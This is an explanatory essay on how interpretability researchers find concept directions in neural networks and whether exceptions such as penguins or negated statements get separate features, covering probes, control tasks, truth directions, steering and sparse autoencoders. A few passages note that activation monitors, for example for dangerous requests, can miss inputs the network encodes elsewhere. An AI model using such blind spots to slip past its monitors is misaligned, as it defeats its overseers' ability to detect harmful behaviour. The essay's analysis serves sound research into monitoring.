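# How concept directions in neural networks are identified, and whether exceptions to a concept get separate features

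## What it means for a concept to have a direction, and for an exception to have its own

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right, but this alone does not reveal what the numbers inside the network represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. One of their main working ideas is that many human concepts, such as "plural" or "bird", correspond to directions in the space of these internal numbers.

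Most concepts have exceptions. For example, penguins are birds that do not fly, and "went" is a past tense without "-ed". A network with a direction for "bird" might handle penguins through an additional direction used only for them. It might instead make small adjustments across components it uses for all birds, or never activate the bird direction for penguins. These arrangements can produce the same outputs, and researchers can mistake one for another even when they use tools to examine the network's internals.

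### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input. If the list had only two numbers, the activation for "robin" would be a point on graph paper. Large language models use lists of several thousand numbers, so the point sits in a space of several thousand dimensions, but the geometry works the same way.

Language models are mostly transformers, a design in which each word or piece of a word carries a running activation, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. A transformer layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward block, which works on each word separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the update for one layer as two additions:

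x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the activation is the word's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this decomposition as central to the whole field. Suppose an early block adds a "bird" vector at the word "penguin", and a later block adds a vector that lowers the chance of the word "flies". The bird vector stays in the sum unless the network has learned either to cancel it by adding its negative or not to add it at "penguin" in the first place.

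### Concepts as directions

A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which one can read or change the presence of a concept. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the general claim its current form, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, …, the activation is the sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …. For example, the activation for a text about a happy cat includes the cat vector plus the happy vector, each scaled by its strength. The strengths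 can be any function of the input, however complicated, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

Adding a concept's vector in and reading its strength back out are different operations, and they can require different vectors. Reading uses a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat vector gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat. Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish a feature's representation vector, which is added in, from its probe vector, which is used for reading. They construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular. "The direction of a concept" could mean either vector, though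 the two point in nearly the same direction if both have length close to one and the readings are accurate.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a good counterexample to the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim specify one feature, model, layer and dataset. Their example of why this matters is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when distinguishing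 "my piece" from "your piece", which showed that the network linearly encoded whose piece it was.

The survey also reports that linear structure depends on frequency. Relations whose terms often occur together in training text, such as country and capital, tend to have a linear form, and rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to, even where the model has learned them well. Many exceptions are rare. A failed search for an exception's direction may therefore reflect rarity, and says little on its own about how networks treat exceptions as such. (Irregular verbs are a useful contrast, since "go" is among the commonest verbs in English.)

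### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and language involves more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature also produced a weak signal for those with overlapping directions.

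Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two on-or-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. h is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature, while the best linear readout recovers at most half. A feature can therefore be present even when a linear readout recovers it poorly.

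Superposition leaves room for exceptions to have their own features. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of neurons a layer needs to keep every feature linearly readable grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, though roughly with the square of the number active at once. Lack of space is therefore a weak argument against a penguin direction. But this saving depends on overlapping features rarely being active together, and a child concept (penguin) never occurs without its parent (bird). If the two features point in opposite directions along one line, as in Shi and colleagues' example, they cancel to zero for every penguin. A network that needs both signals would probably keep them on well-separated directions.

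### The network's features and the analyst's latents

Researchers have to estimate a trained network's features because nobody has a list of them to check against. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on labeled activations. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. These entries are called latents. A latent is part of the analyst's tool and may not match a feature of the network.

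A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activations exactly even when its latents do not match the directions the network adds. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for every bird and a further (0, 1) for penguins, so that a penguin's activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs this activation exactly by using both. A dictionary with latents (1, 0) and (1, 1) also reconstructs it exactly, using only the second. An analyst with the second dictionary would find the penguin latent on and the bird latent off, and might conclude that the network does not represent penguins as birds, even though the penguin's activation includes the bird component (1, 0).

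Good scores on standard evaluations do not show that the network uses the features a sparse autoencoder finds. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the claim that some decoder can recover information about a concept to an account that correctly predicts how the network behaves under changes the account was not fitted to. The claim that an exception has its own feature in the network is about what the network uses, so it belongs in the upper half of that scale.

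### Three kinds of exception

Writers on this subject often treat penguins, irregular verbs and mislabelled pictures as one phenomenon. They pose different problems for a network.

A penguin is an atypical bird, in that people regard a robin as a better example. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) uses this contrast to test language models. But the general answer, "yes, it is a bird", is still correct for a penguin, so nothing needs to override it. An item that people judge atypical also does not necessarily have an unusual position in activation space. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared how close items lie to their category name in models' embeddings with how typical people find them, and found modest correlations at best. The layers that best separated categories from one another were poor at preserving the structure within each category.

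Penguins and flying are a different case, because a penguin lacks a default property of birds. "Birds fly" is a generic, a generalisation that stays true despite exceptions. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and on learning that Tweety is a penguin, withdraws that inference but still believes that Tweety has feathers. The exception also shouldn't affect unrelated objects. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes problems in which one object is a stated exception to a default and the model should still apply the default to another.

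An item can also break a rule outright. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but the past tense of "go" is "went", not "goed". Psychologists have long disputed whether regular and irregular forms need separate mechanisms. Experimenters create artificial rule-breakers by deliberately mislabelling training examples, such as labelling a picture of a cat "dog". *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) would class "went" as an exception, because the generalisation and the instance are both correct, and the planted label as an error, because the instance is faulty. Training, however, penalises "goed" and the true label "cat" in the same way. The two cases also differ in how often they recur, since "went" appears in many sentences, while a mislabelled picture may be a single image with nothing to connect it to other errors. Results about planted labels may therefore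 not apply to verbs, and are even less likely to apply to penguins.

### Persistence and override

When the general answer is wrong for an exception, something in the network, which we call the override, must make the output depart from that answer. Whether an exception "has its own feature" is then two independent questions. The first is whether the general concept's signal persists in the activations on the exception. The second is whether the override is dedicated, with a direction or units of its own, or distributed over units that also serve the general rule.

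A network can have a dedicated feature for an exception whether or not the exception also activates the general concept, as a layer with two numbers shows. Let the first coordinate represent "bird" and the second "penguin", and let a later layer decide whether the animal flies by taking a dot product with the readout vector (2, −3), where a positive score means "flies". A robin at (1, 0) scores 2. A penguin at (1, 1) scores 2 − 3 = −1, because the penguin signal outweighs the bird signal, which is still at full strength. A second network might place penguins at (0, 1), where they score −3 with no bird signal. Both networks classify robins as flying and penguins as not flying, and both have a dedicated penguin coordinate, but only the first keeps the bird signal for penguins. Intermediate cases are also possible, since a penguin at (0.4, 1) scores −2.2 with a weakened bird signal. *Putting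 a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model, in which an output is a weighted sum of feature strengths, to study how networks lose old skills.

Asking further questions only partly narrows down a network's internal representation. With the readout (2, 0) for "has feathers", the first network gets penguins right, while the second scores them at 0. But the second network can answer correctly with the readout (2, 2) instead. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) show in *All or None* that language models with different internal representations can assign identical probabilities to every next word. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all such equivalent models or in none, so behaviour does constrain the internal representation somewhat. It doesn't constrain parts of the activation that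 don't affect the output, so a bird signal could persist there.

Some evidence suggests that persistence is the ordinary case. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that a child concept keeps its parent's vector and adds a perpendicular refinement, which would put penguins at (1, 1). They tested this prediction on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar hierarchical geometry in simple word embeddings and derived it from how often related words appear near each other. This makes the pattern more robust but weaker evidence of a mechanism for inheriting properties, because it can arise without one. Lee and colleagues add that the theory of Park and colleagues covers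 only the last layer, and that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. None of this work examined what happens when a model must give the exceptional answer.

In the distributed case there is no penguin coordinate. Suppose the layer records "bird" and four properties that some other birds share: swims, is heavy, stands upright, lives by cold seas. In the readout for flying, "bird" has a weight of 2 and each of the four properties has a weight of −0.75. A penguin has all four and scores 2 − 3 = −1, as before. A mallard has only the first, so it scores 1.25. A puffin swims, stands upright and lives by cold seas, so it scores −0.25, and the network wrongly predicts that it can't fly. An exception built from shared properties risks affecting similar cases in this way, although a real network with thousands of dimensions has many ways to reduce the problem.

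One can still compute a penguin direction in this network by subtracting the mallard's activation from the penguin's. Penguins score higher than other birds along this vector, and a probe might find it and perform very well. But the vector is made up of weight, posture and habitat, so altering activations along it would also change the answers for puffins and swans. A direction that detects the exception is therefore easy to find, and evidence for a dedicated override has to show that the network relies on that direction for the exception and for little else.

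The main practical question is whether an exception still activates the general direction. A developer who monitors a general direction, such as one for dangerous requests, will miss any dangerous request that the network encodes elsewhere, as the second network does with penguins at (0, 1). If the general signal is still present but something else outweighs its effect on the output, the monitor still works, even when the output shows no sign of the danger.

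## Finding a concept direction from labelled examples

The most direct way to find a concept direction is to collect inputs labelled as showing the concept or not, run the network on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and compute a vector that separates the two sets. If the concept is "bird", robins and penguins get the same label, so the calculation does not mark penguins as exceptions. How well the direction fits penguins depends on how the method weights a small group whose activations may be unusual.

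### From labels to a vector

A logistic probe, the commonest kind of linear probe, turns an activation x into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and w is then the candidate concept direction. Examples already far on the correct side of the boundary have almost no effect on further changes, so w depends mostly on the examples near the boundary. If a flat boundary separates the two sets perfectly, w gradually turns toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between them.

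The difference of means needs no training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The vector runs from the average activation of the non-members, μ⁻, to the average activation of the members, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark also used a corrected version, Σ⁻¹θ. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much examples with the same label vary in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where they vary a lot. The result is the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that it matches the logistic probe's direction when data are unlimited and both sets have the same covariance.

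Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of whether a direction matters to the network's output. They train a linear classifier to tell activations for, say, striped objects from activations for random pictures. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), then measures how the network's score for a class such as "zebra" responds to a small step along v:

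S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The function h maps the layer's activation to the zebra score, and its gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast that score changes with each number in the activation. If S(x) is positive, making the activation slightly more "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

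### Why reading and writing need different vectors

A network may write a concept into an activation along one vector while the best readout uses another, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's distinction between representation vectors and probe vectors allows. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains why training tends to produce the readout. Suppose each activation is a sum of a signal and a distractor:

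x = αs + βd

Suppose an activation is αs + βd, where s = (1, 0) is the concept's direction and d = (1, 1) is a distractor. The strength α depends on the concept, and β varies independently of it. To recover α, the weights must satisfy w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, which gives w = (1, −1). The second number in the activation contains no information about the concept, but its weight is as large as the first's because subtracting it cancels the distractor. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain imaging, where a decoder gives negative weight to an uninformative spot to cancel noise.

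The difference of means estimates the writing direction. If β has the same average among members and non-members, it drops out of the subtraction and θ points along s. The covariance correction turns θ toward the reading direction. When examples with the same label differ mainly along d, it moves (1, 0) close to (1, −1). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) cites a formula from Haufe and colleagues that converts a reading direction w back to a writing direction by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the activations. If α and β each have variance 1, that matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

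In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) built probes from estimated writing vectors so that each probe responded only to its own feature. These probes performed about as well as trained ones, both in small networks that copy or reverse number sequences and in language models processing simple sentences.

A probe can give exceptions a low score even when the network has added the general signal at full strength. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for every bird and a further (−0.5, 1) for penguins, which puts penguins at (0.5, 1). Along (1, 0), a robin scores 1 and a penguin only 0.5, as if the bird signal had weakened. Along (1, 0.5), both score 1. If the probe's training data contains no penguins, nothing in it favours (1, 0.5) over (1, 0).

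Marks and Tegmark compared the logistic direction with the difference of means by adding each to a model's activations. They computed both truth directions from statements about cities, added each one at the end of false statements about Spanish words, and checked whether LLaMA-2 models then called the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, though the two were about equally good at classifying the statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of the difference of means may not hold in larger models.

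A strong effect also does not show which concept a vector represents. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from probable and improbable text that made no factual claims, and it scored 0.70 in the smaller model. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements.

### What control tasks guard against

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising words one at a time. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

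selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones.

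The linear probe's 71.2% is the more worrying figure for research on exceptions. A probe for "bird" could pick up a property that robins and sparrows share and memorise "penguin" as an extra case. Testing it on new sentences about penguins would not reveal this, because the word is the same. The test has to use exceptions that are absent from the training data, such as kiwis or emus.

Probes that separate exceptions from ordinary members can overfit even more easily. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any 1,000 points into any two groups. So we learn nothing about the network when a probe perfectly separates ten penguins from 990 other birds in its training data.

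A good control task targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let it recover the right answer when transplanted. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For atypical birds, word frequency is an obvious shortcut, and a similar control could shuffle labels among equally common words.

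*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but its other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that activations carry information about which word is present, so success on random tags does not come entirely from the probe.

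Even a selective probe shows only that a concept can be read from a network's activations, not that the network uses it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, point out that a later layer can map two well-separated groups to the same output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, report that removing the components behind a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B cut the score by more than half but never changed the model's predicted next word.

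### Ninety typical members and ten exceptions

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each input. Ninety typical members of a concept produce (2, 0), ten exceptions produce (0, 2), and 100 non-members produce (0, 0). The vectors for the typical members and the exceptions are perpendicular, so the two groups share no direction.

The members' mean is (1.8, 0.2) and the non-members' mean is (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1.8, 0.2). A typical member scores 3.6 along this direction, an exception 0.4 and a non-member 0. A threshold halfway between the two means is 1.64. It wrongly classifies all ten exceptions as non-members and gets the other 190 cases right, for an accuracy of 95%.

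Along (1, 1), every member scores 2 and every non-member scores 0, so a threshold of 1 gives 100% accuracy. A logistic probe would find this direction because it leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The covariance correction gives the same direction. Members differ from one another only along the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the correction discounts that line and keeps the direction perpendicular to it. (Σ has no inverse in this simple example, but adding a little noise in every direction gives it one.) The network never adds (1, 1) for anything, even though a probe along that direction classifies every example correctly.

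If the exceptions are at (2, 2) instead, they have the typical members' full vector plus one of their own. The probe along (1, 1) still scores 100%. Its accuracy is the same whether or not the two groups share a feature, so neither high accuracy nor perfect separability shows that they do.

Even the difference of means can fail while AUROC is perfect. When the exceptions are at (0, 2), every member still scores higher than every non-member along (1.8, 0.2), so AUROC is 1.0, but a monitor with its threshold at 1.64 would miss every exception.

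It is more informative to train the probe on typical members alone and report its accuracy on exceptions separately. The direction is then (2, 0). Exceptions at (0, 2) score 0, the same as non-members, while exceptions at (2, 2) score 4, the same as typical members. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these two cases. The test isn't conclusive, however, because overlapping vectors can lower the exceptions' scores, as in the penguin example above.

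Experimenters can also train one probe per subgroup and compare the directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this for six kinds of moral content, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal, in small open models. The comparison used the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, as in the 90/10 example. The cosine averaged 0.26 across pairs of moral directions, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If each direction is the sum of a common moral vector and a perpendicular part of its own, the common vector makes up about a quarter of the squared length. This estimate is rough, because each probe had only 64 training examples for 2,049 parameters and noise pulls cosines toward zero.

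### Robins, penguins and typicality

Few studies of typicality in language models have measured a probe's accuracy on atypical examples such as penguins. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, measured the probability that models gave to a category name, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". They tested 565 items in ten categories that people had rated for typicality in the 1970s. The rank correlations between these probabilities and the human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. All the models gave higher probabilities for typical items on average, but the contrast was weaker than in people. A baseline that only counts sequences of up to five words did about as well as several of the smaller models, so part of the effect may come from common phrases.

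Misra and colleagues also tested generalisation. People are more likely to extend an unfamiliar property to all birds if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do. The researchers used invented words, as in "robins can dax", and measured the probability the models assigned to "all birds can dax". Two side effects of the wording explained 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers corrected for these, the models again matched human judgments only modestly.

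These models are now old, but the 2025 study *From Tokens to Thoughts* also found modest correlations. A model may give "bird" a lower probability after "a penguin is a" because its bird signal is weaker for penguins, or because "flightless" has become a likely next word. Output probabilities can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe trained on typical birds and tested on atypical ones could.

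### True statements that contain "not"

Researchers have run this kind of test on truth. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but it is unusual among true statements if the examples are nearly all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and concluded that it had learned something merely correlated with truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. They collected statements on six topics, including city locations and Spanish translations, and negated each by inserting "not". They recorded activations at the final full stop, in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and fitted this model:

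a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

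Truth therefore lies along t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P in negated ones. The dot product of these vectors is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so a direction learned from affirmative statements transfers to negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and gives reversed answers if t_G is shorter.

Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics left out of training. The general direction, t_G, classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive one misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Their two-step classifier, which uses t_G and an estimate of polarity, averaged 93.9% accuracy. An ordinary logistic probe trained on both kinds of statement averaged 94.5%, so adding negated statements to the training data was enough to fix the failure. The two-step classifier did better on unfamiliar material, correctly classifying 95% of a model's clear lies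 and truthful replies in role-playing scenarios, against 79% for the logistic probe.

This is a case of persistence, since the general truth signal is still present in negated statements. It is a poor example of a dedicated exception feature, because t_P is equally strong in affirmative and negated statements and only its sign changes. One truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would describe the same plane and fit those statements equally well. Bürger and colleagues prefer the general direction because true and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not along t_P.

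It is also unclear whether t_P represents truth at all. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might have a feature for whether two things are closely associated. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Such a feature would produce this reversal because it would correlate with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

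Later studies found that this two-direction structure changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. This matches the prediction from the dot product. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a general property of truth directions.

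Models differ in how deep in the network the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements align. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, halfway through the network, an affirmative truth direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated statements. A general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise argues that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

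Results also depend on the position in the text. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments that transfer a truth signal from one claim to another in Qwen3-8B. Transfers at the end of the claim had exactly the expected effect in 82% of cases when both claims had the same polarity, but in 26% when they had opposite polarity. At the token where the model gives its answer, both figures were above 80%.

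Unusual formats cause similar problems. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably, so the longer conversations evidently still contained a usable signal that the original readout did not detect.

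A flexible probe can hide the fact that a concept's direction varies across mixed data. Vicidomini compared a single direction, computed from pairs of true and false sentences that differ in one word, with a full logistic probe. On 45 pairs of common facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, they had 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini's explanation is that the truth direction varies with the kind of fact, and that a logistic probe can combine several directions, while a single direction has to work for every kind. This is the same problem as in the 90/10 example, with more groups, though part of the drop comes from facts the model hasn't learned.

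### Parents and children

Park, Choe and colleagues' theory of hierarchical concepts makes a definite prediction about atypical members. If the vector for "penguin" is the vector for "bird" plus a perpendicular refinement r, then

v_penguin · v_bird = (v_bird + r) · v_bird = |v_bird|²

The same holds for "robin", whatever distinguishes robins from other birds, so penguins and robins should score equally along the bird direction. A probe trained on robins and sparrows should then also identify penguins as birds.

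The evidence for the theory comes from unembeddings, the fixed vectors that the network compares with its final activation to score each vocabulary entry as the next word. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues estimated concept vectors from unembeddings using WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. As the theory predicted, parent directions were perpendicular to the directions that distinguish their children. But the unembedding for "penguin" is the same in every sentence, so it can't be used to test whether the bird signal weakens when the sentence is about flying.

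Nava and Wyart, who traced the hierarchy to word co-occurrence, describe a looser geometry that does not require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. They examined the principal components of word vectors for symmetrical portions of WordNet. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The leading components separated broad branches of the hierarchy, and later ones separated finer branches. The same pattern appears in language models.

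The two accounts may make different predictions about atypical birds such as penguins. Exact perpendicularity predicts that typical and atypical birds score the same along the parent direction. If a word's position depends on the words that appear near it, a bird mentioned mostly alongside ice, fish and seals could score lower. Comparing the scores of typical and atypical birds would help to decide between the accounts, provided that the experimenter estimated the direction without using the atypical ones. A covariance correction that included them would treat their difference from other birds as noise and reduce the gap between the scores.

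### Steering that works on average

Steering means adding a concept vector to activations to change a network's output. Average steering results can also hide exceptions. Marks and Tegmark report effects averaged over many statements. An average of 0.8 could mean that every statement moved 80% of the way from false to true, or that 90 out of 100 statements moved the whole way and the other ten moved just as far in the wrong direction.

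A vector could push some inputs, such as negated statements, the wrong way. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. Adding the affirmative vector to a negated statement's activation therefore moves it toward the false end of the negated direction, by about 40% of the vector's length. The effect on the output depends on which direction the later layers use. If they use the general truth direction, which lies between the other two, the same addition moves the activation toward "true".

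TCAV calculates a sensitivity S(x) for each input, which could reveal uneven effects, but the TCAV score is only the share of inputs for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would easily pass the significance test, even though more "stripedness" would not raise the zebra score on a tenth of the zebra pictures. Those pictures might be scattered at random or might form a recognisable subgroup. Reporting S(x) separately for typical and atypical zebras would show which.

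*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering effects vary considerably between inputs. The method averages the differences between paired activations to get its vector, and steering is more reliable when those differences point in similar directions. In the 90/10 example, ninety of the differences are (2, 0) and ten are (0, 2). Adding their average, (1.8, 0.2), moves a non-member nearly all the way to the typical members but hardly at all toward the exceptions.

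## Finding features without labels: sparse dictionary learning

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Sparse dictionary learning, usually done with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels because it learns directions by reconstructing a large collection of activations. It could therefore find a direction for penguins without anyone looking for one. But because the concepts aren't specified in training, whether a rare case gets a direction depends on the method's settings as well as on the network.

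### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to break down the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a very small language model. They trained on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. An SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

z = W_enc x + b_enc
f = σ(z)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with x, plus a constant, gives the latent's score in z. The nonlinearity σ sets most scores to zero, and the ones left over are the latents' activations, f. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

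loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) measures how active the latents are, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose a penguin's activation is (1, 1), and an SAE has three latents with encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7), each with a constant of −0.1. The scores are 0.9, 0.9 and −1.5. Setting the negative score to zero leaves two active latents. If the decoder columns equal the encoder rows, the reconstruction is (0.9, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.02.

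A latent's encoder row and decoder column can differ in a trained SAE. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the row as reading from the residual stream and the column as writing to it. This is the same distinction as the one between probe vectors and representation vectors. Researchers usually take the decoder column as the latent's direction.

### The L1, TopK and JumpReLU versions

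Ideally S(f) would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. The original SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, together with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. The L1 penalty shrinks every activation. If perfect reconstruction requires a latent to have activation r, the loss at activation a is (r − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = r − λ/2. With r = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

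A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, keeps scores above the threshold unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents. That number has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient. If three latents have scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3, ReLU keeps all three, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the first two.

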